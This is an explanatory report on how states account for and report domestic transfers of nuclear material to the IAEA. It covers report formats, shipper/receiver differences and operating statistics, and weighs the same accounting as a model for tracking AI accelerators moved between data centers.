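# Nuclear material transfers between domestic facilities as a model for moving AI accelerators between data centers

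## Why states report nuclear material that never crosses a border

A fuel fabrication plant makes fuel assemblies for power reactors by stacking uranium oxide pellets in metal tubes and bundling the tubes together. Even when the plant trucks fresh assemblies to a reactor in the same country, it reports a domestic shipment and the reactor reports a domestic receipt. The government forwards both reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body in Vienna that verifies the peaceful use of nuclear material.

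When a cloud company moves a rack of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, between two of its data centers in the same country, it updates its own asset register. No international body receives a report, because AI hardware has no counterpart of the IAEA. Proposals to borrow from nuclear practice go back at least to 2023, when Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* listed "accountancy reporting" among the checks for data centers with cutting-edge chips. Whether a country should report these moves the way it reports moves of fuel, and whether it should count by chip, server, rack or site, depends largely on what the nuclear reports are for.

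### What the reports are meant to catch

Safeguards are the measures the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts declared nuclear material to weapons or unknown purposes. Most countries accept them through a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which follows the model text in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. The stated objective is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and the deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection.

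The IAEA safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the making of a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out: 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium of lower enrichment. Fresh fuel for power reactors usually belongs to the last group. At 4 percent enrichment, 1,875 kg of uranium contains 75 kg of uranium-235. By the glossary's estimate, a state would need roughly three to twelve months to turn such material into weapon components, compared with seven to ten days for plutonium metal.

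States must report nuclear material that never crosses a border because the IAEA is checking the conduct of the state itself. A government that wanted a bomb could move material from a declared plant to a secret one in the same country, and its customs records would not show the transfer. INFCIRC/153 therefore covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on a state's territory or under its control anywhere, and it requires an account for each site.

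Domestic transfers also offer two ways to hide a theft that records of border crossings would not expose, both listed in the glossary as concealment methods. The first is to overstate a shipment. Suppose a plant has secretly given up 100 kg of uranium. Its manager can record sending 1,100 kg to a reactor when the truck carried 1,000 kg, and the plant's books will balance. The false entry can be detected if the reactor separately reports what arrived and someone compares the two records. The second is to borrow material. A facility with a shortage brings in material from elsewhere in the country while inspectors are there and returns it after they leave.

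A state can falsify its reports from both ends of a transfer so that they match, which is one reason INFCIRC/153 also provides for independent measurements and observations by the IAEA. Reports also do not cover material that a state never declared. After undeclared material and activities were discovered in some states with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA began a programme in 1993 to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. That programme led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access.

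### Who reports to whom

A facility's operator measures the nuclear material that comes in and goes out, keeps the records and takes inventory periodically. A national authority collects and checks the operators' data and sends the country's reports to the IAEA. The IAEA compares those reports with the facility's records and with what its inspectors find there. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) advises that the national authority be independent of operators and of anyone who promotes nuclear energy.

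The IAEA starts verification from a state's own declarations instead of compiling separate accounts from scratch. INFCIRC/153 directs it to make full use of the national accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication. An IAEA guide for states warns that the quality and timeliness of declarations significantly affect how efficiently inspectors can work.

The handbook compares the arrangement to a bank. Guards and vaults discourage outside robbers, but they cannot show whether an employee has taken money. Accounts can show that money is missing, whoever took it and however they did so, but only after the loss. The bank's own auditors correspond to the state authority, and outside auditors, who check that the management is not stealing, correspond to the IAEA. A lock provides most of the protection in a vault that nobody opens, but the handbook adds that accounts matter more as material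 is used more often and more people have access to it.

### Areas and batches

Each nuclear material account covers a material balance area, which is an area for which the operator can determine the quantity in every transfer in or out and, when necessary, the stock inside. Most facilities form one area. A large, complicated plant may have several, and a state can group small users of nuclear material, such as laboratories, into a single area.

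A state reports to the IAEA when nuclear material crosses the boundary of a material balance area, but not when it moves within one. A reactor crew can therefore move a fuel assembly from the storage pool into the core without a transfer report. Because what counts as a transfer depends on where the boundaries are drawn, INFCIRC/153 sets rules for drawing them. It relates the size of an area to how accurately the operator can establish a material balance there, and it lets a state request a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets.

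The unit of entry is the batch, which is material that the operator accounts for as a unit and describes with a single set of specifications or measurements. A batch may be one fuel assembly, a group of identical items or a quantity of loose powder. The operator, the state authority and the IAEA agree in advance on typical batches for each facility, so the level of detail in a nuclear report is negotiated, within limits. One state's accounts can list some items singly and others in groups.

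### Three reports and two formulas

After an initial report of everything a country holds, three kinds of report keep the account going.

- The inventory change report records each increase or decrease in a material balance area. Domestic shipments and receipts belong here, along with imports, exports, losses and the plutonium that forms in a reactor.
- The physical inventory listing sets out every batch actually present on the day of a stocktake.
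- The material balance report brings the two together. It starts from the previous stocktake, adds and subtracts the changes since then, and compares the result with the new stocktake.

The comparison rests on two formulas:

Book inventory = previous physical inventory + increases − decreases

Material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory

The book inventory is the amount of material that should be there, and the physical inventory is the amount the operator found. The difference is positive if some material is missing and negative if the operator found more than expected. The physical inventory then becomes the opening figure for the next period.

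The following example uses made-up figures to show how the accounts might add up at each end of the fuel shipment. It counts whole fuel assemblies because they are easier to follow, although official accounts give the weight of each element, even at a reactor.

| | Reactor (assemblies) | Fabrication plant (kg of uranium) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous physical inventory | 150 | 40,000 |
| Increases | 50 | 200,000 |
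| Decreases | 46 | 195,000 |
| Book inventory | 154 | 45,000 |
| Physical inventory | 154 | 44,700 |
| Material unaccounted for | 0 | 300 |

If the operator forgot to report one receipt, the reactor's book inventory would be one assembly too low and the stocktake would show a surplus. An unreported shipment would show up as a shortage. The operator would have to explain either difference, even if no one had done anything wrong.

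### Countable items and bulk material

The zero and the 300 kg in the table are both ordinary results. Most reactors are item facilities, where material stays in separate, identifiable units that nobody opens. Inspectors can count assemblies, read their identification and check that they are intact, so material unaccounted for should be zero. Any other figure indicates a problem, often a bookkeeping mistake, that the operator has to investigate.

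A fabrication plant is a bulk handling facility. Uranium passes through it as gas, powder and loose pellets, some of it clings to pipes and filters, and every weighing or chemical analysis carries an error. The operator therefore expects the measured inventory to differ from the records. The operator, the state authority and the IAEA each compare the difference with its estimated uncertainty to test whether it is larger than measurement error would explain.

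The IAEA glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 0.3 percent (one standard deviation) for closing the material balance at a uranium fabrication plant. For the 200,000 kg that entered the plant in the example, that is 600 kg, so a gap of 300 kg would be unremarkable. At 4 percent enrichment, those 600 kg contain 24 kg of uranium-235, about a third of a significant quantity. The problem is harder for plutonium, because the expected uncertainty for reprocessing is 1 percent. In a balance covering 800 kg, one standard deviation is therefore 8 kg, a full significant quantity. According to the handbook, the amount unaccounted for is an estimate of how much might have been available to divert and is not in itself a sign of diversion.

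The fuel in the opening example enters the fabrication plant as bulk material and leaves as numbered assemblies, so it moves from bulk accounting to item accounting. Accelerators, by contrast, are items throughout their working lives. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors at a data center count the chips and use unique identifiers to confirm that the right ones are there. They rate this check as highly feasible within a year.

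### From accelerator to data center

An accelerator is a processor built for AI computation, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A server holds several accelerators, commonly eight, along with ordinary processors, memory and network connections. A rack is the cabinet that holds the servers, and in some recent designs 72 accelerators in one rack work together almost as a single machine. A data center is the building or group of buildings that supplies the racks with power, cooling and network links.

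Data centers vary widely in size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures them in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container, while ten thousand draw about 10 megawatts and need a cooling plant that is visible to satellites.

### Why anyone would want to know where the chips are

For the United States, the immediate reason is export control. The US government restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. The median estimate from Epoch AI, a research group, is that smuggled chips make up roughly 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, about as much as the American laboratory xAI had at the time. The range is wide, and at its upper end, smuggled chips would have made up most of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which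 enforces the controls, has very limited resources for following chips through a supply chain that spans many countries, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

A treaty body would have a different reason to track chips. Several proposed agreements would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model, and inspectors can check such a limit only on chips they know about. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that computing hardware suits this kind of control better than data or algorithms do, because large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, sellers can withhold chips, and operations can be counted. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban concentrations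 of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Two ordinary servers hold that many chips and were worth about $500,000 in 2025. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) points out that checks developed for export control could later serve an international agreement.

Public knowledge is far less complete than either purpose requires. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them but has identified the facilities for only 15 percent of the total. The 15 percent figure comes from a search for large, visible sites, so a fuller search would find more.

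A first count of AI chips might be fairly easy. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie expect that a census based on chip makers' records and any government registries could reach very high coverage, because a few multinational companies hold most data-center chips in a limited number of large sites. They are less optimistic about perfect coverage, since a government could pressure companies to falsify their records or secretly run its own data center.

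A census also goes out of date as hardware moves. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a treaty body would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins, provided every new chip then goes into a monitored facility. That holds only if the chips already recorded remain accounted for. If a rack can leave one site without anyone confirming that it reached another, the treaty body would have to search again.

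## How a domestic shipment and receipt are reported, step by step

Suppose a plant that makes uranium dioxide powder sends 20 drums of it to a fuel fabrication plant in the same country. The shipper measures the contents as 1,000.0 kg of uranium at 4 percent enrichment. The drums leave on 17 June and arrive the next day. On 6 July the fabrication plant finishes its own measurements and gets 998.6 kg. Published rules determine almost every entry the two plants would make for this shipment.

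INFCIRC/153 governs what the reports must contain and when the state must send them. The state and the IAEA settle the details in subsidiary arrangements, whose general part consists of numbered chapters called codes. Code 10 sets the layout of the reports, in places down to the number of characters in a field. Each plant has its own facility attachment, which specifies which entries its operator may use. The 2001 model text of Code 10, *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use*, uses an imaginary country named Neptune.

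Neptune reports in the "fixed" format, which gives every field a set place on an 80-character line. *Nuclear Safeguards Reporting System Requirements Specification* (Cain, Kovacic and colleagues, 2018), a guide for software developers, traces this layout to the 80-column computer cards of the early 1970s. A newer "labelled" format allows fields of varying length and suits countries with large nuclear programmes. Both formats contain the information INFCIRC/153 requires, and the example below uses the fixed one.

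### From the plant's ledger to Vienna

The powder plant first enters the shipment in its accounting records. For every inventory change, INFCIRC/153 requires those records to show each batch's identity and weight, the measurements used to calculate the weight, the date, and the areas the batch left and entered. The operator turns the entry into one line of an inventory change report and sends it to the state authority. The fabrication plant does the same after the drums arrive.

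The state authority forwards the two reports to the IAEA, and it also needs to know whether the drums arrived. Cain and colleagues recommend that the national system link each shipment to its receipt and flag any shipment that has no receipt after a set time, so that someone investigates. A single shipment record can link to several receipt records, and vice versa.

The IAEA adds the lines to the inventory it keeps for the country and does its own transit matching, pairing reported shipments with reported receipts. It sends the state the results of this matching and, twice a year under INFCIRC/153, a statement of the book inventory of each material balance area. The state can learn from these that the IAEA's books differ from its own.

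The powder plant subtracts the uranium from its books on 17 June, and the fabrication plant adds it on 18 June. Overnight, the 1,000 kg of uranium is on neither plant's inventory and appears in the accounts only as a shipment with no receipt yet. If an incident on the road led the state to suspect a loss above an agreed limit, the state would have to send the IAEA a special report without delay.

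### What one line contains

The two lines for the powder would look like this in the fixed format. "XXA1" and "XXB1" are made-up codes for the areas of the powder plant and the fabrication plant.

| Field | Shipment line | Receipt line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry number | 7 | 3 |
| Continuation of the line above? | blank | blank |
| Date of change (year, month, day) | 260617 | 260618 |
| From | XXA1 | XXA1 |
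| To | XXB1 | XXB1 |
| Type of change | SD | RD |
| Key measurement point | 2 | 1 |
| Batch name | P-0617 | P-0617 |
| Number of items | 20 | 20 |
| Material description | GQLB | GQLB |
| Element | E (enriched uranium) | E |
| Weight of element | 1000000 | 1000000 |
| Unit | g | g |
| Weight of fissile isotopes (g) | 40000 | 40000 |
| Isotope code | G (uranium-235) | G |
| Measurement basis | M | N |
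| Explanatory note attached? | blank | blank |
| Correction to report number | blank | blank |
| Correction to entry number | blank | blank |
| Record type | 2 | 2 |

A header above the lines gives the country, the facility, the area, the period and the report number. Each area numbers its reports consecutively, whatever their type, so a missing report would leave a visible gap. Each report has at most 99 lines. The area, report number and entry number together permanently identify a line.

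The two lines are deliberately mostly identical. *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use* requires both plants to report the batch under the same name and material description. The shipper must not reuse that name for another batch of similar material going to the same receiver. These rules allow a computer to pair the lines.

The material description consists of four one-letter codes. Here G means ceramic-grade powder, Q means dioxide, L means a drum of 20 to 50 litres, and B means pure, stable, unirradiated material. The key measurement point is the place in the plant where staff measure, receive or ship the batch.

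The measurement basis shows where a weight came from. The powder plant enters M because it measured the uranium itself. The fabrication plant enters N on the receipt line because it is using a weight measured elsewhere. If it later listed the drums in a stocktake without measuring them again, it would enter L, for "labelled". A reader of the accounts can therefore tell whether two matching figures come from two measurements or from one that the receiver copied.

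The type of change is a two-letter code, and a handful of these codes cover transfers:

| Code | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| SD | Shipment to another material balance area in the same country |
| RD | Receipt from another material balance area in the same country |
| SF | Export |
| RF | Import |
| SN, RN | Shipment to, or receipt from, a permitted military use outside safeguards |
| DI | Shipper/receiver difference |

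In a domestic transfer, one government collects the reports of both the shipment and the receipt. An exporting state doesn't hold the importing state's accounting report, although it should have its trading partner's confirmation that the material arrived. Sometimes the exporting state knows only the destination country, in which case Code 10 allows a country code in place of the receiving area.

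### When the reports are due

The state must send an inventory change report as soon as possible, and no later than 30 days after the end of the month in which the change occurred or the operator established it. The lines for 17 and 18 June are due by 30 July.

A change on the first day of a 31-day month can therefore go unreported for 60 days. If a truck left on 30 June and arrived on 1 July, the shipment line would be due on 30 July and the receipt line on 30 August. For up to a month, the IAEA could not tell from the reports alone whether the drums had gone missing or the receiver still had time to report them.

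This pace is fast enough for low-enriched uranium but not for plutonium metal, which a state could turn into weapon components in little more than a week. An inventory change report that meets its deadline may still arrive after the components have been made, so the IAEA has to rely on inspections, seals and cameras for early warning.

Unlike for domestic transfers, the state must notify the IAEA in advance of a transfer across a border if the amount exceeds one "effective kilogram", which is 625 kg of uranium at 4 percent enrichment. For exports, it must normally do so at least two weeks before anyone prepares the material for shipping.

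### The missing 1.4 kg

The fabrication plant's scales and laboratory give 998.6 kg, yet its receipt line has 1,000.0 kg. This is not an error. Code 10 requires the receiver to book a receipt at the shipper's figures, and the IAEA's handbook explains that any different result goes into a later line of its own. That line has the code DI and the date on which the receiver determined the difference:

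Shipper/receiver difference = shipper's figure − receiver's figure = 1,000.0 kg − 998.6 kg = 1.4 kg

A positive difference reduces the receiver's inventory and a negative one increases it. The full set of lines for the batch is short:

| Date | Reported by | Code | Uranium (g) | Uranium-235 (g) | Due at the IAEA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 June | Powder plant | SD | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 30 July |
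| 18 June | Fabrication plant | RD | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 30 July |
| 6 July | Fabrication plant | DI | 1,400 | 56 | 30 August |

The receiver books the receipt at the shipper's weight, even though it may already doubt that figure, so that the SD and RD lines agree to the gram and show that the consignment arrived. The DI line then shows whether the two plants agree on how much was in it. If the receiver booked 998.6 kg instead, the shipment and receipt would not match, and an analyst would have to work out whether the cause was a typing error, a lost drum or an ordinary difference between the two plants' scales.

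The separate line also keeps the disagreement out of the receiving plant's balance. Suppose the fabrication plant began the period with 20,000.0 kg, received only this shipment, shipped nothing, and found 20,997.6 kg at its next stocktake.

| Entry in the material balance report | With the DI line (kg) | Without it (kg) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beginning physical inventory | 20,000.0 | 20,000.0 |
| Receipts | 1,000.0 | 1,000.0 |
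| Ending book inventory | 21,000.0 | 21,000.0 |
| Shipper/receiver difference | 1.4 | none |
| Adjusted ending book inventory | 20,998.6 | 21,000.0 |
| Ending physical inventory | 20,997.6 | 20,997.6 |
| Material unaccounted for | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Without the DI line, the plant would appear to have lost 2.4 kg, although 1.4 kg of that may never have arrived. Investigators can use the line to limit their search inside the plant to 1.0 kg and ask both plants about the other 1.4 kg. INFCIRC/153 requires the state to have procedures for reviewing shipper/receiver differences and allows inspectors to verify information about their causes.

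A single difference of this size matters little. It is 0.14 percent of the shipment, and about 1,340 identical shortfalls would add up to a significant quantity of uranium-235. A run of differences that always favoured the same plant would deserve more attention, because random measurement errors should fall on both sides of zero.

The DI line also exposes an overstated shipment, but only if the receiver makes its own measurements. Under Code 10, a plant that weighs the uranium but accepts the shipper's enrichment figure still enters M for "measured". The 56 g of uranium-235 in the example relies on that shortcut, since it assumes 4 percent enrichment at both ends. If the shipper had given a false enrichment figure, the receiver would have copied it into its own accounts under a code that suggests an independent check.

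### A shipment of numbered fuel assemblies

In September the fabrication plant sends four finished fuel assemblies to a reactor. Each assembly counts as a batch under the facility attachments, so the plant writes four SD lines and the reactor writes four RD lines.

| Batch | Uranium shipped, SD (g) | Uranium received, RD (g) | Difference (g) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F101 | 460,200 | 460,200 | 0 |
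| F102 | 459,900 | 459,900 | 0 |
| F103 | 460,100 | 460,100 | 0 |
| F104 | 459,800 | 459,800 | 0 |
| Total | 1,840,000 | 1,840,000 | 0 |

There is no DI line because there is nothing to adjust. The reactor's staff check the assemblies' numbers and condition, then enter the weights the plant supplied. The zeros in the last column therefore confirm that four assemblies with the right numbers arrived, but add no new evidence about the uranium inside.

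Cain and colleagues follow a fuel assembly through its life to show how the measurement codes change. The maker enters M when it ships the assembly. The reactor enters N on receipt and L at its first stocktake. After the assembly has been in the core, the reactor operator calculates how much uranium it has lost and how much plutonium it has gained, then enters M. The operator can use M without a physical measurement because the code indicates who established the figure, and a calculation counts as establishing it.

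If the facility attachments allowed it, the four assemblies could instead form one batch. The plant would then report one SD line with four items and 1,840,000 g of uranium, and the reactor would report one RD line. At 4 percent enrichment, the four assemblies contain 73.6 kg of uranium-235, just short of a significant quantity, so each is worth tracking.

The choice matters when something goes wrong. If F103 stayed behind, separate lines would leave one shipment open, and the IAEA would know which assembly to ask about. Combined lines would show four items shipped but only three received, and someone would have to check the plant's records to find out which was missing. If the truck delivered F207 instead of F103, separate lines would not match, but combined lines could still match if the weights were the same and nobody compared the numbers on the assemblies.

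The fixed format can limit the level of detail because it allows only eight characters for the batch name, which is enough for "F103" but not for a long serial number.

### Correcting a line

INFCIRC/153 bases reports on the data available on the day of reporting and allows mistakes to be corrected later, with no time limit.

Suppose a clerk at the powder plant typed 1,100,000 g instead of 1,000,000 g in line 7 of report 41. The plant cannot edit the old report, so it writes a new line in a later inventory change report. The new line has the correct weight, repeats the other entries, and has "41" and "7" in the two correction fields. To add a line it forgot, the plant gives the number that would have come next in the old report. To cancel a line, the plant marks that line with the letter A, which removes it from the accounts. Cain and colleagues advise operators to stop at 90 lines per report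 to leave room for additions below the limit of 99.

The old line remains on file, so anyone reviewing the accounts can trace the changes from the first version to the last. If the fabrication plant had already recorded its receipt using the shipper's wrong figure, it would need to correct its own line too.

Corrections are for mistakes and for improved measurements of a quantity already in the accounts. INFCIRC/153 classes a shipper/receiver difference as an "adjustment" instead. If an operator "corrected" the receipt of the powder from 1,000.0 kg to 998.6 kg, the inventory would be right, but the disagreement with the shipper would not appear in the list of differences.

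### American, European and British rules

A state that has to report to the IAEA by about the end of the following month needs its operators' figures sooner. *Inventory change reports*, a page of eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the American rule, 10 CFR 75.34. A licensee that transfers material under IAEA safeguards must report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by close of business on the next working day, and the receiver must report within 10 days of the material's arrival. If the drums had moved between two American plants, the shipper's report would have been due on 18 June and the receiver's on 28 June, a month before the IAEA's deadline. Both use Form 741, which has one portion for the supplier and another for the receiver. An importer fills in both portions.

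In the European Union, operators report to the European Commission, which applies the safeguards of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) and may pass the data to the IAEA. A new regulation has applied since 6 July 2025. According to the European Commission (2025), the previous regulation had worked but had slowly become less effective, mostly because technology and the nuclear sector had changed since 2005.

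Under *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), inventory change reports are due 15 days after the end of the month unless a plant has different terms. The June lines would be due on 15 July. An operator with no changes must still send a report repeating the closing inventory, so the European Commission can tell a month without changes from a missing report.

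Euratom uses the same codes as the IAEA but treats the whole European Union as domestic. SD and RD cover moves anywhere within the Union, so a shipment from Germany to Spain has the same code as one between two German plants. SF and RF are for trade with countries outside the Union. Euratom also subtracts the book inventory from the physical inventory, while the IAEA does the reverse, so a missing kilogram is negative in Euratom's accounts and positive in the IAEA's.

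The regulation also applies to anyone who transports nuclear material or stores it on the way. They may accept it or hand it over only with a signed and dated receipt that names both parties and describes the material. Where security requires it, a consignment number traceable to the plants' records can replace the description. The companies keep these documents for at least five years and do not include them in the monthly reports.

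In Britain, the schedule to *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* (2019) lists 45 fields for an inventory change report, including the header, compared with 47 in the new Euratom form. Both include a transaction number, which is the same on every line that describes one physical move. A move needs several lines if, for example, a truck carries three batches or one batch contains both uranium and plutonium. Each report covers only one area, however, and each operator numbers its own transactions, so the two ends of a move are linked by the batch name, which the receiver has to copy from the shipper. The shipper must also give the receiver all the information needed for the report.

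On the British and Euratom forms, the operator corrects an error by cancelling the wrong line with the letter D and entering the right one with the letter A. If the operator left a line out altogether, it enters that line with the letter L, for "late". Each line has a check code that a computer calculates from the line's contents, and a deletion can cite the code of the line it removes.

Forms of this size are easy to get wrong, even for the people who draft them. The British schedule's instructions for a deletion put the old report's number in field 38 and the old line's number in field 39, but the schedule's own list assigns field 38 to comments and field 39 to the burn-up of reactor fuel. The numbers in the instructions match the Euratom form.

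### What operators leave out or combine

The IAEA's handbook expressly exempts movements inside a material balance area from reporting. INFCIRC/153 has no express exemption, but one follows from its definition of an inventory change, in which a domestic shipment goes to another area or out of safeguards and a domestic receipt comes from another area or into safeguards.

Some events inside an area require a line in the report even though nothing crosses the boundary, such as a reactor producing plutonium or a plant blending two kinds of uranium into a third. An operator may also have to report moving material from one batch to another, with a decrease in the old batch and an equal increase in the new one. The total for the area stays the same, and neither entry counts in the material balance.

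Euratom operators have to keep a list of items and their locations, as up to date as they reasonably can, and show it to inspectors. An inspector can therefore look up an assembly's position in a storage pool even if the operator never reported to the Commission that it was moved.

Small users are excused from more reporting when a state groups them in a single area. The IAEA's handbook describes this option for places that customarily use one effective kilogram or less. A transfer between two laboratories in the group crosses no area boundary, so it needs no domestic shipment line. INFCIRC/153 allows the IAEA to combine areas even at separate sites, if this is consistent with its verification requirements.

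The European Union has an extreme version, a "catch-all" area that exists only on paper. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the application of Regulation (Euratom) No 302/2005* (2005) describe it as covering many holders, each with a very small quantity. Individual holders can still be identified within the group, because the current Euratom form has one field for the code of a small holder that ships material and another for the code of one that receives it.

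Operators can also report small transfers together. INFCIRC/153 permits a state to report small amounts, "such as analytical samples", as one inventory change if the subsidiary arrangements provide for it. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a plant that sends a few grams every day to its laboratory, which is in a different area. The plant can report one shipment of 30 items at the end of the month, with a comment explaining the sum, instead of 30 separate shipments. The 2025 regulation keeps this option, but each plant's own terms must include it. The combined entry preserves the total weight and the number of samples but not the date of each move.

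A state can also ask for a full exemption. INFCIRC/153 caps the total that may be exempt in the country at any time, using a formula that allows more material at lower enrichment. For uranium enriched to 4 percent, the cap is 125 kg if the state uses none of the allowance for other enriched uranium or plutonium. The exemption is an inventory change with its own code, so the IAEA sees the material leave the accounts. If the operator wants to process or store the exempted material together with safeguarded material, safeguards must apply to it again.

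Euratom's relief for small holders is narrower. A holder whose material stays unchanged for long periods can report once a year instead of every month. If any material moves, the holder must still report it within 15 days of the end of that month, like everyone else.

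## What decades of operating records show

In 2019 the IAEA had 269 inspectors and received 778,615 inventory change reports, about 2,100 a day. These figures come from its *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020). Governments normally keep these restricted annual reports private, but the 2019 report later appeared on a law blog, and the 2012 report also leaked (Carnegie Endowment, 2013).

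The 778,615 items are probably single lines rather than whole reports. Safeguards covered 717 facilities and 607 areas for small holders in 2019, and if each had filed one report a month, the total would have been about 16,000. The tables for individual countries also label the items "reporting units". The number varies from year to year and was 877,373 in 2018.

It also varies between countries in ways that have little to do with the size of their nuclear industries.

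| State (2019) | Facilities | Inventory change entries | Entries per facility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lithuania | 4 | 54,138 | 13,535 |
| Romania | 9 | 70,562 | 7,840 |
| Germany | 67 | 131,344 | 1,960 |
| Canada | 33 | 6,568 | 199 |
| Japan | 125 | 21,633 | 173 |
| South Korea | 46 | 7,906 | 172 |

Lithuania sent more than twice as many entries as Japan, with a thirtieth as many facilities. Lithuania may have moved far more material that year, or its facilities may have agreed on smaller batches. The volume of reporting depends heavily on how facilities define a batch.

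Inspectors' work has changed much less than the paperwork. The table combines data from the 2019 report with IAEA figures for 2023 and 2025, the latter taken from Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The first figure for 2019 is the total of inspections, facility design checks and visits under additional protocols.

| | 2019 | 2023 | 2025 |
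| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verifications in the field | 2,953 | 3,136 | nearly 3,000 |
| Seals verified | about 25,900 | 26,000 | more than 24,000 |
| Surveillance cameras | 1,425 | 1,376 | nearly 1,400 |
| Satellite images acquired | 1,951 | 1,768 | more than 2,800 |

### Late reports and weak checks

Most states with significant nuclear activities send their accounting reports, and timeliness was improving when the 2019 report came out. Among states with comprehensive agreements and more than minimal nuclear activity, the number that failed to send all the required reports had fallen for three years in a row, and the number with significant delays had fallen slightly. Late reporting had been a concern before then, and Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment said the 2012 report gave timely reporting more attention than any earlier one he had seen.

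States do worse with the broader declarations required under additional protocols, which cover matters such as sites and research as well as nuclear material. In each of the seven years to 2019, more than 30 percent of the states with a protocol in force had problems submitting these declarations. In 2019, 23 states submitted none, although 21 of them had little or no nuclear material.

In 20 states with at least one facility, the national authority had limited ability to check operators' data independently before passing it to the IAEA, so an error at a plant would probably reach the agency uncorrected, even in a report filed on time. The IAEA also found that some authorities lacked legal powers, staff or independence from the operators they were supposed to supervise.

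Bulk material creates additional accounting problems. In 2019 the IAEA evaluated the material balances of 85 areas and found biased or poor measurements, or poor bookkeeping, at 21 areas. The accounts of those 21 showed statistically significant discrepancies, or trends in one direction, in figures such as material unaccounted for and shipper/receiver differences. If all 21 were among the 85, about a quarter of the evaluated areas had such problems.

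The IAEA found no sign of diversion at any of them. It also found no sign that declared material had been diverted in any of the 183 states where it applied safeguards that year. The IAEA based these findings on inspections, samples and other information as well as the accounts, because a badly calibrated scale and a slow theft can produce the same discrepancy.

The records show that reporting runs on a large scale and that errors come to light. No one can turn that finding into a success rate, because we don't know how many governments gave up a plan to divert material for fear of getting caught, or how many diversions went unnoticed. To estimate how many went unnoticed, someone would have to plant false entries or hide material and see how often the system caught it, and ordinary operating statistics don't include such tests.

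### When a state stops reporting

Iran's case shows how much the accounts depend on a state's cooperation. In 2019, Iran sent 4,490 inventory change entries from 21 facilities and received 432 inspections, compared with 279 in Japan. Military attacks hit Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. By 3 September, the IAEA (2025) had received no accounting reports on any safeguarded facility in Iran since the attacks, though inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant on 27 and 28 August.

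In September 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board that the agency had been unable to verify Iran's programme for more than a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*.

The reports have deadlines and consecutive numbers, so the IAEA knew at once that they had stopped. But the last inventory only shows where the material was before the attacks, and it becomes less useful the longer inspectors stay away. The agency warned in 2025 that the risk that it could not give assurance about declared material grew with time.

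Access can also fail at a single location. In 2019 the IAEA could not verify what had happened to some nuclear material that Libya had previously declared at one location. For that year it withdrew its broader conclusion that all nuclear material in Libya remained in peaceful use, and concluded only that the declared material did.

### Pairing shipments with receipts

Software does the first round of transit matching, and staff examine whatever it cannot pair. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) reports about 900,000 transactions a year, of which about 500,000 were transfers within or between countries. The software could pair about 95 percent of the domestic transfers but only 25 percent of the foreign ones.

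The gap matters a great deal for workload. Suppose that 400,000 of the transfers were domestic and 100,000 foreign:

| | Transfers | Share the software pairs | Left for staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic | 400,000 | 95% | 20,000 |
| Foreign | 100,000 | 25% | 75,000 |

At these rates, foreign transfers create more manual work than domestic ones once they exceed one sixteenth of the total. But 20,000 leftover domestic transfers would still be a lot for a person to read, and the 5 percent failure rate is for the easier case, where one government collects both reports.

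When the shipper's and receiver's reports don't match, material is rarely missing. The receiver may have renamed the batch or entered its own weight instead of the shipper's. Two plants in the same country may use different codes for the same kind of material. Gilligan and colleagues concluded that inaccurate reports delayed matching more than late ones did.

Foreign transfers add problems that a clerk cannot fix alone. The nuclear-weapon states report many imports and exports under a voluntary arrangement, which they apply differently. One state may report a shipment that its trading partner chooses not to report, and some voluntary reports lack fields that the software needs. Officials at a 2016 workshop at Oak Ridge National Laboratory worked through made-up examples of unusual cases, including an export addressed to a decommissioned plant and a cargo ship that broke down and returned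 to port after the state had reported the export.

When staff in Vienna can't resolve a transfer, the IAEA lists it in a quarterly notice on imports or in the half-yearly statement it sends to the state. The national authority asks the plant, the plant checks its records, and one side sends a correction. Gilligan and colleagues urged authorities not to accept transfers that stay open for "months, years, or even decades", and pointed out that transfers become harder to resolve the longer they stay open.

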